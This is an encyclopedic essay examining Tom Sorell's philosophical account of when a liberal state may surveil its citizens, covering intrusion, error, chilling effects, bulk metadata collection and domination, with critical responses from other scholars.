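# Tom Sorell's moral theory of surveillance and privacy

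## When a liberal state may watch its citizens

Tom Sorell, Professor of Politics and Philosophy at the University of Warwick, writes on the ethics of surveillance, particularly on when a liberal state wrongs its citizens by watching them. He also advises some of the institutions he writes about. According to the University of Warwick's *Tom Sorell* page, he is vice-chair of a biometrics and forensics ethics group at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and in 2020 he became chair of the West Midlands Police ethics committee. He holds that surveillance can wrong people in several distinct ways, and that a state may run those risks only to protect interests its citizens cannot do without.

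Sorell worked out much of this account in two research projects funded by the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme. DETECTER ran from December 2008 to December 2011 on a grant of €1.8 million, with Sorell, then at Birmingham, as principal investigator. According to the University of Birmingham's *Influencing Detection Technologies, Counter Terrorism, Ethics and Human Rights*, it aimed to identify the legal and moral standards that detection technologies in counter-terrorism must meet. The researchers also held six rounds of closed meetings with police, intelligence officers and the firms that build the equipment. SURVEILLE ran from February 2012 until 2015 and covered organised crime and city security as well as terrorism. Its philosophers, lawyers and engineers assessed the same technologies in parallel, to find out which could be effective, ethically acceptable and lawful all at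 once. Sorell led the work package that compared the technologies. Martin Scheinin, a human rights lawyer at the European University Institute in Florence, led the work on law and ethics, and he and Sorell wrote the closing synthesis.

*Synthesis report from WP4, merging the ethics and law analysis* (Scheinin and Sorell, 2015) defines surveillance as the targeted or systematic monitoring of people, places, things or information flows in order to detect conduct or hazards and respond to them. A council that films the same alley every night to catch people dumping rubbish is conducting surveillance, but a neighbour who glances over the fence is not. Preventive policing, the setting that concerns Sorell most, is police action meant to identify and stop a crime before anyone commits it.

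Surveillance of this kind carries moral risk: the chance that a practice wrongs someone, even when its purpose is legitimate. Guelke, Sorell and colleagues (2013), in *Matrix of Surveillance Technologies*, explain morally risky action with a simple case. Pushing someone to the ground is normally wrong, but it is the right thing to do if nothing else will keep that person from being hit by a car. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on DETECTER (CORDIS is the European Commission's public record of the research it funds) lists three key moral risks:

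- Intrusion is unpermitted penetration of a part of life that convention protects from observation or reporting, above all the body, the home and the mind. Someone who hides a microphone in a couple's bedroom intrudes.
- Error is wrongly identifying someone as a suspect or a threat, with the harm that follows. A traveller spends a night in a cell because he shares a name with a wanted man.
- A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, inquiry or association because someone may be watching. A student drops an essay on an extremist group for fear of what her searches will look like.

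### From Kant to vital interests

Sorell gave his first full answer to why a liberal state should ever run these risks in his 2009 report for DETECTER on the moral risks of preventive policing. He looked for a liberal theory that could do justice to liberty, privacy and counter-terrorism together. He found theories in the tradition of John Locke too utopian about human beings. Thomas Hobbes was more realistic about them, but he wanted to give all power to one sovereign, which no liberal can accept. Sorell settled on a modified version of Immanuel Kant's theory, which avoids both faults. Sorell (2016), in *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice*, explains the realism he finds in Kant: people who live together under law are only imperfectly rational, so lawmakers have to threaten penalties as well as appeal to reason.

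On the Kantian view, privacy is mainly the space a person has to deliberate and choose a plan of life without interference. Secret surveillance reduces that space, so it needs a strong justification. Sorell thinks terrorism provides one, both because it kills and injures people and because terrorist groups show contempt for impartiality, the principle around which liberals design their institutions. He therefore holds that police may use secret surveillance to prevent a crime as grave as a terrorist attack, provided that evidence guides their choice of targets. He sets the same condition on profiling, and rejects it entirely where a government has rewritten its detention and trial procedures ad hoc for terrorism cases.

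The same theory protects people who sympathise with terrorists. Someone who thinks a bombing was deserved, and says so, has formed and voiced a view but has not helped anyone to plant a bomb. Sorell therefore opposed the "glorification" provisions of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, while accepting limits on actions that contribute to attacks. He still had doubts about the offence in 2016, because people who post approving comments online may be posing rather than taking steps toward an atrocity. His distinction between voicing a view and contributing to an attack gives less guidance when speech does both, as with a recruiter's sermon.

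By 2015, Scheinin and Sorell were starting the argument from vital interests instead, namely survival and freedom from serious pain, illness, hunger and debilitating addiction. A government has a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to take a distasteful measure if nothing else can protect such an interest. They compare this to a wartime government seizing private buildings and vehicles to defend the population. Terrorism threatens bodily security and a people's power to govern itself without violence. Organised crime enslaves some victims, addicts others, and corrupts police and courts. Staying in office is not a vital interest. A government has no right to protect itself against citizens who are hostile but peaceful, and it may not watch people to govern more efficiently or to win the next election.

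Scheinin and Sorell doubt that a vote would settle whether a surveillance programme is justified, because the drawbacks and benefits of surveillance are so hard to demonstrate that even a large majority might not be well informed. They ask instead whether the protection of genuine vital interests motivates the programme, and whether the programme works. These tests leave a good deal to officials' judgment, so the second part of their argument calls for democratic control as a check. Citizens who cannot see what their government does cannot tell whether it is carrying out their will, so surveillance should be as public as possible. Police may act covertly only against great and imminent harm, when they reasonably believe that no open method is available in time, and even then they should first get permission from bodies under democratic control.

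### How serious is serious enough

In Sorell's simplest definition, a serious crime is an unlawful act intended to cause serious harm. The 2016 paper refines this definition, starting from the work of Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg, who rank crimes by the offender's culpability and by how far a typical offence lowers the victim's standard of living. Homicide ranks highest because it takes the victim's life, while car theft ranks far lower because the victim loses only a replaceable amenity.

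This works well for crimes with an obvious victim and badly for perjury, bribery or tax fraud. To cover those, Sorell borrows from Hobbes after all. He discards the absolute sovereign but keeps the idea that courts, tax offices and regulated markets hold off violence and poverty, so that people who undermine them do serious harm even when they injure nobody in particular. A crime is serious, he concludes, if it meets any one of four conditions:

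1. It intentionally inflicts on an identifiable victim a harm that ranks high on von Hirsch and Jareborg's scale, as murder and rape do.
2. Its general or organised commission would undermine institutions that protect a basic standard of living, and the legislature has evidence of such commission. Bribery of judges is an example.
3. Its general or organised commission sustains an institution that depends heavily, as the participants know, on crimes of the kind in condition 1. Importers of hard drugs and buyers of child abuse images both sustain markets of this sort.
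4. It is organised and large in scale. Even film piracy can qualify.

Condition 4 is very broad, and Sorell accepts that a crime can meet it without being grave enough to justify intrusive surveillance. He thinks such surveillance could well be right against police officers who take money from gangs, because their corruption makes other crimes easier. He doubts that it would be right against high-volume DVD piracy, unless the piracy gave investigators a way into a big gang that they might then bring down. His account therefore limits surveillance mainly through proportionality, the requirement that the harm prevented be great enough to warrant the means, rather than through the definition of serious crime.

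Scheinin and Sorell ask for more justification when an operation is preventive than when police are investigating a past offence, because in a preventive operation there is often no crime yet and the suspects may include people with no criminal record. They ask for still more when the operation ends in arrest and prosecution on secretly gathered evidence, and for less when the police only let the suspects know that their plan has been discovered.

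Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, two leading critics of preventive justice, argue that punishment has to be proportionate to what a person did, whereas the logic of prevention calls for whatever will significantly reduce future harm. Sorell replies that department stores prevent theft with cameras, tags and unarmed guards. Shooting shoplifters at the exit might work better, but the idea of prevention does not oblige a store to do it. This is a good reply to the claim that prevention has no room for proportionality, but it does not show that actual preventive laws are proportionate, and Sorell concedes that some are not. Under the UK's Serious Crime Act 2007, courts can restrict a convicted person's work, travel and contacts for up to five years after the sentence. He thinks this could be unjust to a minor offender with no ties to a gang.

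### The decision tree

For preventive operations, Scheinin and Sorell arrange their main considerations as a decision tree. An official answers four questions in order, and the first answer that counts against the operation ends the inquiry with the verdict "prima facie unjustified".

1. Is the surveillance targeted? It must be directed at a particular person or persons, not at anyone and everyone.
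2. Does the targeting have a specific basis? Police need some evidence or intelligence of wrongdoing. Failing evidence against a particular individual, they may reasonably watch people who fit an evidence-based profile.
3. Does it take place in public or private space? In a park or a street, people expect others to see them. A home or a private car is private, and so, by convention, is a hotel room or even a restaurant table.
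4. Is it overt or covert? Only overt surveillance passes, because citizens can then inspect what the police are doing, and the people under observation know to keep to themselves what they would like to conceal.

In the decision tree, surveillance is "prima facie justified" only if it is targeted, based on specific evidence, carried out in public places and done openly. An example is uniformed officers standing outside a football ground to watch a man whom an informant has named as planning a fight. Very little detective work against careful criminals meets all four conditions. If the tree's verdicts were final, they would rule out practically every phone tap and hidden camera in preventive policing. But "prima facie" means "at first sight", so after an unfavourable verdict the police can still justify the surveillance if they have a further argument for it.

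SURVEILLE's main example illustrates such an argument. The project's police partner wrote a fictional but realistic 15-stage investigation, lasting years, of a group that imports drugs and plans to bring in a firearm. At some stages the police watch covertly in public places, and at others they intrude on private space. Both kinds of surveillance fail the tree. Scheinin and Sorell think the more intrusive stages can still be justified, because the firearm threatens life and, in the circumstances, the police could hardly stop the plan, or even gather evidence for a prosecution, without covert surveillance in private places. They also warn that an operation that is right on balance may include stages that are wrong, and that official permission does not settle the moral question, or even the legal one, because the local law may fall short of human rights standards.

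Scheinin and Sorell then change the example so that there is no gun, but the police have a chance to dismantle a whole drug network. If the rightness of an action depends on its effects on welfare, a large fall in addiction, violence and fear could, in theory, outweigh the intrusion. The Kantian argument of 2009, which protects each person's room to deliberate, does not so easily justify intruding on a few people to benefit many others. The two justifications lead to the same conclusion about the gun but may well lead to different ones about the network. Scheinin and Sorell also stipulate that the benefits outweigh the intrusion, which police officers cannot do when they apply for a warrant.

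### Is untargeted surveillance really worse?

Katerina Hadjimatheou, a research fellow who worked with Sorell on both projects, challenges the first step of the tree. In *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, she argues that untargeted surveillance often treats people less like suspects than targeted surveillance does, although critics often complain that it treats everyone as a suspect. Her reason is that stigma comes from being singled out. A police officer who searches one passenger on a crowded platform marks that passenger out in front of everybody else, whereas a speed camera checks every driver who passes. Similarly, a school that screens every pupil for drugs humiliates nobody in particular, but if it screens only those who fit a dealer's profile, it may turn classmates against them. A low number of arrests also does not show that blanket checks fail,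 since their usual aim is to deter.

One objection is that the authorities express suspicion when they choose whom to monitor. Hadjimatheou answers that only drivers can break a speed limit, so it would be perverse to check anyone else. She accepts that the objection holds in other cases, for instance if the police watched the owners of a certain kind of car to catch tax evaders.

Her argument damages the tree less than it first seems to, because she limits it herself. She thinks untargeted surveillance suits the rules of a particular institution or activity, such as a school, a road or an airport. It does not suit the criminal law in general, because anyone can break that law anywhere, and the state could enforce it this way only with something like the surveillance network in George Orwell's *1984*. Untargeted surveillance also intrudes on far more innocent people than targeted surveillance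 does. Scheinin and Sorell built the tree for preventive policing, where the criminal law is usually what is at stake, so their first step still holds there. But their reason for it should be that watching everyone intrudes so much on innocent people for an uncertain benefit, not that it brands them all as suspects. Outside preventive policing, the tree gives poor results. A speed camera, for example, fails at the first question even though it operates openly, on a public road, to save lives.

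The second step is harder to defend. Scheinin and Sorell accept an evidence-based profile in place of evidence against an individual, but Hadjimatheou finds that profiling carries a higher risk of discrimination than any other method she considers, including watching everyone and watching one known suspect. If she is right, an official who follows the tree will reject the speed camera but accept the profile, which is more likely to discriminate, as long as officers apply it openly and in the street.

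## Intrusion into the body, the home and the mind

The decision tree distinguishes only between public and private space, so it yields the same result for a microphone in a suspect's car and a camera in his bedroom. Sorell also needs to tell deep intrusions from shallow ones, because he thinks police need a stronger justification the deeper they intrude. *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination* (2018) starts from people's reasons for wanting to be unobserved. Observation can inhibit them or spoil intimacy. It can also let a stranger share their experiences, or learn personal facts about them, without their consent and for no good reason. Secret observation is worse, because someone who doesn't know about a camera may humiliate himself in front of it.

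### The three zones

Nobody can expect to go unobserved everywhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, Thomas Scanlon argued in 1975 that societies define zones of privacy, where people can act without staying alert for observers. Sorell's theory also uses zones of privacy, and the three main ones are the body, the home and the mind.

Sorell mainly means the naked body when he writes about the body. Conventions require people to cover themselves and others not to look, so each person decides who sees what. Undressing in front of someone is normally an intimate act, and a hidden watcher takes away the choice of who sees. The harm can be much worse than embarrassment, because exposure makes people sexually vulnerable and can reveal an illness, a disability or an old injury that provokes revulsion or helps an attacker.

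Sorell defines the home by its use, as the place where people sleep, expect to be safe and return by default when they are not busy elsewhere. A homeless person who keeps a sleeping bag in a particular doorway has a home in this sense, and someone who divides the week between a flat and an office may have two. A hotel room, a car or an airline seat can be a temporary home. By convention, outsiders enter or look in only when invited. A camera or microphone breaks this convention even if no one enters, because, as Scheinin and Sorell point out, it lets the observer see or hear what someone inside would. The people observed then lose the place where they can most easily be themselves and try out opinions on family and friends.

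This definition protects people who own nothing, but it makes the zone's edges hard to draw, since an airline seat is in full view of the next passenger. Guelke and Sorell (2016), in *Violations of Privacy and Law*, accept that the protection weakens as people move into public space. Diners in a restaurant have to put up with glances, but not with a stranger who stares at them all evening.

Sorell treats the mind as the set of capacities a person uses to decide what to believe and do, and leaves aside whether anyone else can know what a person's experiences are like. He holds that it is morally wrong to force people to disclose their convictions or to think aloud. This matters most where a regime expects everyone to profess the official creed. Sorell argues in *Policing with Big Data* (2020) that it matters elsewhere too, because people who cannot make up their minds in private are likely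 to repeat the views of their parents, their leaders or their class.

Sorell considers the mind the most important zone because adults use it to decide who may see their bodies and enter their homes, and he thinks the mind does not depend on the other two zones in return. This second claim is too strong because, by his own account, people use the privacy of the home to work out what they think, and police who want a suspect's unguarded thoughts usually get them by bugging the suspect's home.

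Sorell's reasons imply a fairly clear order of intrusiveness among methods of surveillance, though he does not number them. A secret camera in a bedroom is the most intrusive, because it intrudes on both the body and the home, and it is hard to think of any legitimate interest in watching someone naked or having sex. A bug hidden elsewhere in a home is nearly as intrusive. It picks up relatives and visitors whom nobody suspects, and police have no reason to listen to even a guilty man's family life unless his family is involved in the crime. Watching a suspect in the street is much less intrusive, though following him is more intrusive than waiting outside the bank he is expected to rob.

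Automatic number-plate recognition, in which cameras read the plates of passing cars so that police can check them against lists, is a mild form of surveillance that enters none of the three zones of body, home and mind. Sorell still counts it as a small incursion, because private life includes whatever people lawfully do in their own time, and the cameras record tourists' trips as well as robbers'.

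### What stalkers do to the mind

Stalking, which usually doesn't involve the state, better supports the priority of the mind. Guelke and Sorell study stalkers who keep track of, and keep contacting, a person with whom they have had or imagined a romance. Most stalkers are men whom their victims, typically women, already know; in some studies prior acquaintances make up close to 80 percent of cases. The victims suffer from anxiety and insomnia, and their work and confidence collapse. Many become preoccupied with what the stalker will do next, sometimes even after a court has sent him to prison. Guelke and Sorell call this an occupation of the mind. It also spoils the home, because a woman who cannot stop thinking about her stalker has nowhere to retreat to, especially not a house she once shared with him.

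Guelke and Sorell conclude that legislators have misidentified the central wrong of stalking, which is the takeover of the victim's mind. California's stalking law requires a credible threat to safety, and a Scottish law of 2010 requires that the victim suffer fear or alarm. Guelke and Sorell think violence makes stalking worse, but that the takeover is serious enough to criminalise by itself.

Guelke and Sorell also argue that stalking usually invades privacy more deeply than state surveillance does, even when the state watches openly, because stalking is more personal. A repairman who sees a messy kitchen, for example, embarrasses its owner less than a neighbour would, since he has no personal interest in her. When states do intrude as deeply as stalkers, they tend to behave like them, for instance by constantly imposing themselves on an activist. A state can also arrest the people it watches,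 but Guelke and Sorell think this power makes a violation of privacy worse without being the same wrong. Their comparison is convincing about the depth of intrusion, but it gives no reason to fear the state less overall.

Stalking is also a problem for any theory that says privacy is only about information. A man who stands outside his former wife's window every night may learn nothing new about her, but he wrongs her by forcing himself on her attention.

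### Access or control?

Philosophers disagree about what a person loses when she loses privacy. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Daniel Nathan and danah boyd connect privacy with control over information about oneself, while Herman Tavani and James Moor connect it with the access others have. If a clerk copies a patient's medical file and locks the copy in a drawer unread, the patient has already lost some privacy on the control view. On the access view, she loses it only when somebody reads the file.

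Sorell defends the access view chiefly with examples. In the 2018 chapter, an earthquake buries a man's letters under tons of rock. He no longer controls them, and they are still legible, but nobody is likely to read them, so Sorell sees no loss of privacy. A defender of the control view could answer that nobody else has gained control of the letters either. That answer does not apply to Sorell's other example, in which someone gets hold of another person's diary but steadfastly refuses to read it. If being in a position to read the diary were enough for intrusion, this person could not keep its contents private however scrupulously he behaved, which Sorell finds incredible.

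Sorell's diary example succeeds in separating intrusion from other wrongs, but it does not show that holding other people's secrets is harmless. It would be odd to tell a man who returned a diary unopened that he had invaded its owner's privacy. But the owner has still lost something, because she depends on his restraint until she gets the diary back. Judith Jarvis Thomson would say that anyone who takes a diary violates a property right, whatever he does with it afterwards.

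In *Policing with Big Data*, Sorell adds the case of a politician who tries to suppress the news that he took a bribe. When the news gets out, the politician loses control of accurate information about himself, but nobody has violated his privacy, because voters are entitled to know whether their representative can be bribed. Publishing photographs of the inside of his house to satisfy readers' curiosity would violate it. The comparison supports the access view less than it seems to, because readers gain access in both cases. Access therefore explains the difference no better than control does. The difference depends on a judgment about which facts are the public's business, and a control theorist can make the same judgment.

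In *Privacy, bulk collection and "operational utility"* (2021), Sorell says a person loses privacy when someone else learns sensitive information about her without her consent, and understands and remembers it, unless the information ought to be public, as a criminal sentence or a doctor's qualifications ought to be. Her shoe size would not normally count as sensitive. The definition suits letters and files better than the body, the home and the mind, because it requires the information to be remembered, and a man who spies on a woman undressing has fully intruded at that moment even if he later forgets it.

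### How contact chaining works

Sorell uses the access view mainly to defend bulk collection against the charge that it is a massive intrusion. Bulk collection is the gathering of communications data on very many people, most of them under no suspicion. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was secretly collecting telephone metadata, which is data about calls, such as the numbers, time and duration, but not their content. Rubel, in *Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability in the NSA's Bulk Metadata Program*, reports that the court supervising requests for such data approved an order for "all call detail records".

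The NSA wanted these records mainly for contact chaining. An analyst starts with the telephone number or email address of someone under reasonable suspicion and searches the stored records for everyone in contact with it. Careful terrorists communicate through intermediaries, so the analyst also looks for indirect links. If one of the suspect's contacts repeatedly rings a third number soon after hearing from the suspect, he may be passing on messages, and the analyst can then repeat the search from the third number. Each further link is called a hop, and the NSA's limit fell from three hops to two before the programme ended in November 2015.

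If every telephone leads to 50 new ones, a search that starts from a suspect's telephone reaches 50 others at the first step, 2,500 more at the second and 125,000 more at the third. Analysts can also search without starting from a suspect, for example by asking for all calls in a certain period between one American area code and Syria. Sorell thinks targeted and bulk collection differ in the breadth of the search, with no sharp line between them.

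### How deeply does bulk collection intrude?

Sorell thinks this use of metadata is at most mildly intrusive, although he objects to bulk collection on other grounds, including the false suspicion that long chains of contacts create. Scheinin and Sorell accept that intercepting what Americans and foreigners wrote or said to each other could violate privacy very seriously, even if the NSA reduced the intrusion by picking out only messages that mentioned certain names, terms or topics.

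He first appeals to the difference between metadata and content. Listening to a call is plainly intrusive, but a record that one number rang another reveals little, because the telephone may have several users or the subscriber may have given a false name. Sorell compares a record that does identify someone to a name and address, which police need before they can start watching a suspect. He also observes that public directories have long listed people's numbers without complaint.

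A directory, however, does not list whom people call. If a woman calls a cancer clinic, then her sister, then a hospice, anyone who sees the list of calls can guess what is happening to her. The legal half of the SURVEILLE report that Sorell wrote with Scheinin contains a general version of this objection. It finds that different kinds of metadata combined can reveal more sensitive information than the content of a message, and that nobody should justify surveillance by saying it concerns "only" metadata. The ethical half, which Sorell's 2018 chapter follows, treats long telephone chains as a problem of due process rather than intrusion.

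The finding in the legal half covers ethical risks as well as rights, so the disagreement is not simply between lawyers and philosophers. The two halves are compatible only if the ethical half is about bare links between telephone numbers and the legal half is about many kinds of data in combination. But Sorell's description of bulk collection includes location records from huge numbers of mobile phones, and an agency that adds these to call records can work out where people sleep and whom they visit. He also admits that metadata alone may point to an affair or a gambling habit. The argument from metadata therefore holds only for isolated telephone links, not for the combined records that make surveillance most informative.

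When Sorell makes that admission, he defends his position by claiming that such inferences come from a nosy human being, whereas a computer does the searching. In the 2021 chapter he stresses that the data goes to "machines with no human curiosity". A program that maps a suspect's contacts may register the pizza parlour he often rings, but it can't be curious about what he eats, and an analyst looking for accomplices won't be interested either. This is an extreme form of the repairman's indifference, and it gives us good reason to think that a program which sorts and discards records does not intrude as a voyeur does.

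But curiosity is only part of what makes observation objectionable. Sorell says that intrusion yields information useful for influencing or controlling people, and a machine without curiosity can supply that information efficiently. People also write the queries and read the results. Sorell concedes that security staff have misused bulk databases out of nosiness or for convenience, but replies that such people should not have the job and that nobody suggests the cases are very numerous. The argument that machines lack curiosity applies only to records that no search returns, not to those an analyst sees.

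Most records stay unread, and Sorell distinguishes collecting them from inspecting them. A teacher who collects a pile of examination scripts has not begun to mark them. Likewise, Sorell argues, an agency that stores call records has not examined anyone's calls, and the volume of records protects most people. He knowingly departs from European law here. As he reports, the law treats holding personal data without consent as an intrusion, even if the data is neither content nor sensitive and nobody looks at it. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception interferes with privacy from the moment of interception, and that the interference grows as the agency filters, searches and examines the material. The court was also not persuaded that acquiring metadata is necessarily less intrusive than acquiring content.

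Sorell can agree with the court that reading is worse than storing. He can also accept early legal safeguards, since people who never learn that an agency holds their data cannot complain when someone reads it. But he denies that storage is already an intrusion, and the example of the unread diary supports him. The example of the buried letters supports him less, because an earthquake scatters letters at random, whereas an agency keeps its records in order so that it can find them. Sorell himself says that available information may amount to a loss of privacy if there is a reasonable probability that someone will take it in. That probability is tiny for most citizens, but it is much higher for anyone two hops from a suspect, and it rises for everyone as search tools improve. His distinction between collection and inspection is sound, but whether it is as reassuring as he thinks depends on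 who the person is and how well the agency can search.

### Privacy in public

The philosopher Titus Stahl raises a different challenge in *Privacy in Public* (2020), arguing that the access view has trouble explaining how anyone can have privacy in a public place. If privacy depends on what others can find out, people give it up whenever they step outside. On the control view, they can keep some of it, because laws and customs may still limit what others do with what they see. Stahl cites a 2004 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that permanent surveillance of a person's public conduct is incompatible with a private life.

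Sorell has part of an answer, since he counts lawful activity in one's own time as private life wherever it takes place. That is why he regards number-plate cameras as a small incursion. But the cameras record thousands of drivers whom no officer will ever look up. Recording these drivers and storing call records that no one reads should therefore be treated alike, either as small incursions or as leaving privacy intact. Sorell could resolve the inconsistency by treating both as slight intrusions, which he comes close to doing when he allows that bulk collection may be mildly intrusive.

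Stahl's own argument concerns political speech, which people want others to hear. He imagines an environmental protest where plainclothes police list who attends and what the speakers argue. A speaker wants to persuade her audience, but the officers treat her words as evidence of what she believes and may do. Once she knows this, she has a reason to choose her words with the police file in mind. Her listeners know she has this reason, so they have grounds to doubt that she means what she says, even if she does. Stahl, following Jürgen Habermas, thinks that political decisions get their legitimacy from open discussion, and that systematic surveillance with long-term storage damages that discussion.

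Stahl limits this argument to public debate and says that monitoring traffic or shopping is a less direct danger to democratic legitimacy, so the argument does not show that telephone metadata is intrusive. But if he is right, surveillance can damage a discussion even if no officer opens the file, because it is enough that speakers and listeners expect someone might. Sorell can accept this without changing his view of intrusion, but then he cannot argue that keeping the records is harmless just because nobody has read them.

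## Error, chilling effects and power without oversight

Sorell thinks the NSA's bulk collection was wrong even though he denies that it intruded deeply on most people. His case against it depends on the other moral risks of surveillance and on the consequences of officials taking those risks in secret.

### Suspecting the wrong people

Guelke and colleagues assess error separately from intrusion because either can occur without the other. Police can arrest the wrong man because he resembles a face in a street photograph, which is a serious mistake but doesn't invade his privacy. A bug that records a guilty man's family dinner invades his privacy even if the police have made no mistake. The paper's account is that errors arise when officers misread conversations they overhear out of context, profiling software flags innocent people, poorly trained operators misuse good equipment, or someone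 opens an old file without knowing what the original investigator knew. On this account, error matters morally only when it leads to an intrusive search or an arrest.

Scheinin and Sorell later took a broader view of the harm. They discuss a fictional operation in which a security service has weak evidence linking a man called Omar Gunes to a planned attack, and puts powerful spyware on computers in a few internet cafés. They argue that a suspect released without charge has still lost his liberty for a time, and that being cleared is not the same as never having been a suspect. Publicity can add stigma. This broader view is better, because a man can lose his job once his employer hears that counter-terrorism officers have asked about him, even if they never search or arrest him.

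Such mistakes multiply when investigators look for a few dangerous people in a large population. Sorell does not work out the arithmetic, but two examples with invented numbers illustrate the effect.

If each phone number contacts 40 others, contact chaining reaches up to 64,000 numbers three steps from a suspect. If ten of these belong to accomplices, the other 63,990 belong to people with no part in the plot.

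Suppose that 100 terrorists live among 10 million people, and that a test flags 99 percent of the terrorists and 1 percent of everyone else. The test would flag 99 terrorists and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a terrorist. If police gave everyone flagged a second test, equally accurate and fully independent of the first, they would still have about 1,000 innocent people on their list and 98 terrorists. A second test that drew on the same records as the first would probably do worse.

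These errors also fall more heavily on some people than on others. Sorell gives the example of a search for every call from one American area code to Pakistan, Somalia or Yemen in a given week. Many of the callers simply have family there. Encryption is also weak grounds for suspicion, since millions of people use WhatsApp because it is free. He wants investigators to have a reason for a broad search, and to lose interest quickly in the people it identifies.

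Scheinin and Sorell reject profiles based on race, religion or other group membership and say that police should select people by their individual conduct. This narrows the "evidence-based profile" that their decision tree allows, but selecting by conduct does not remove the problem. A search for people who telephone Yemen, for example, still singles out people of Yemeni origin.

### Chilling effects and trust

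Surveillance can damage people's trust in the police and in one another. Guelke and colleagues connect chilling effects with the loss of trust between citizens, and attribute both kinds of damage to the public's belief that a technology is intrusive, makes mistakes, discriminates, or will spread to new uses.

This emphasis on belief is a good reason to separate chilling from intrusion. A telephone tap that nobody suspects chills no one, however deeply it intrudes, and a dummy camera outside a mosque may keep worshippers away without intruding on anyone. The ethical half of Scheinin and Sorell's report therefore treats self-censorship and the loss of spontaneity online as harms distinct from lost privacy. The legal half treats them as part of privacy, because an assessment of privacy and data protection can usually capture the effects on speech and association too, provided that it includes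 intrusion on third parties.

The lawyers' shortcut avoids counting the same harm twice, but it works badly when the information is already public. SURVEILLE's urban security scenario includes Cybels, a system developed by the technology company Thales for Mexico City, which can monitor social networks for early signs of riots. Users have published the posts themselves, so a privacy assessment may show little wrong. Scheinin and Sorell nevertheless oppose the everyday use of Cybels in peaceful cities, because people who want to organise politically within the law lose something when officials collect their posts without telling them. They would prefer the police to appear openly on social media and ask for information.

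The best-known evidence of chilling comes from studies of online behaviour after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news broke. Views fell immediately by a fifth or more, and the longer-term trend also turned downward. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They had people rate search terms for sensitivity, and found that users became less likely to search for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

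Neither study could show why any particular person stopped reading or searching, and interest in terrorism rises and falls for other reasons. But both support separating chilling from intrusion, because in June 2013 the public learned about surveillance that was already under way. They also raise a difficulty for Sorell's preference for openness. If people censor themselves when they learn about a programme, publicity causes a harm that secrecy avoids. He could reply that citizens who know a programme's limits have less to fear than citizens who discover it through a leak, but these studies do not test that.

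### Five objections to bulk collection

Sorell objects to bulk collection on five grounds: it identifies few terrorists, its search terms can be sweeping or rest on stereotypes, its long chains put too many people under suspicion, it is hard to regulate by law, and legislators have trouble holding its managers to account. Calculations of error support his objections to the search terms and long chains.

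Sorell argues that bulk collection finds few terrorists by contrasting its scale with its results. According to press reports, the NSA collected up to 25 billion device location records in April 2012 alone. In 2014 and 2015, American authorities made only 64 arrests connected with Islamic State, and bulk collection contributed to an unknown share of them.

British evidence is more favourable to bulk collection. David Anderson, a barrister and then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined four powers of the British intelligence agencies in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016). His security-cleared team studied some 60 cases and questioned about 85 officials. He found a proven operational case for three of the powers and a distinct but unproven one for the fourth, bulk interference with equipment. He accepted that the American telephone programme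 had done very little against terrorism, but noted that British agencies use their records far more often and for more purposes, including counter-espionage. His terms of reference excluded the question of whether the powers were proportionate. Sorell's complaint about poor results is therefore strong against the NSA's telephone programme but much weaker against bulk collection in general.

Sorell connects only one American conviction with bulk collection, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident of Somali origin. A jury convicted Moalin in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and Sorell suspects that discriminatory criteria may have brought him to the authorities' attention. In September 2020 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Moalin* that the NSA's telephone programme had broken the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and may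 have violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The judges let the conviction stand because the telephone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. They added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, that impression was inconsistent with the classified record.

The ruling came almost five years after the programme had ended, which strengthens Sorell's objections about law and accountability. But the ruling also weakens his use of Moalin as an example of error. If the records contributed so little to the case, Moalin's conviction is neither a success for bulk collection nor a clear example of the harm it does.

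### Domination and the Stasi

After Snowden's disclosures, critics such as the journalist Tim Shorrock compared the NSA to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Sorell considers this a gross exaggeration. The Stasi enforced a political orthodoxy, whereas the NSA collected telephone records to prevent terrorism. Its informants, of whom there were somewhere between a quarter of a million and half a million over the years 1960 to 1989, told it intimate and sometimes malicious things about the people they worked with, their friends and their families. East Germans lost jobs and went to prison because of these reports. The NSA's analysts worked with impersonal links between telephone numbers and expected most of these links to be innocent, and bulk collection led to hardly any arrests.

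Shorrock worried that tens of thousands of private contractors could see citizens' data. Sorell answers that a few rogue users do not make a system an instrument of tyranny. He is right about the difference between the two states, but his argument from purpose offers limited reassurance about the future. He himself warns that officials can later analyse stored information for purposes quite different from the original one, and a new government would inherit the records and the power to choose new purposes.

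Sorell uses Philip Pettit's concept of domination to explain what remains objectionable. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere, with impunity, in certain choices the other makes. Interference includes threats and manipulation as well as force. A slave whose owner is kind, or too busy to give orders, may do as he likes all day, but the owner still dominates him because the owner could interfere whenever he wished.

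Some people's records happen to link them to a terrorist. Sorell argues that if only information overload or fear of bad publicity keeps the state from arresting them, the state dominates them even if it leaves them alone. He concludes that the NSA dominated a tiny fraction of Americans, whereas the Stasi dominated everyone in East Germany, including members of the ruling party.

The claim about a tiny fraction does not fit Pettit's definition well. Domination depends on what the powerful can do, so it is not limited to the people a search has already flagged. Analysts choose the search terms, and a citizen whose records nobody has yet examined is like the slave whose owner is too busy to interfere with him. Sorell could reply that holding someone's records is not yet a power to interfere with him, because the state still needs evidence and a court before it can imprison anyone. This is a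 fair reply, but it depends on courts and legislators preventing impunity. If they do, the state dominates hardly anyone, but Sorell thinks they largely failed, which would give the state some power over everyone in the database.

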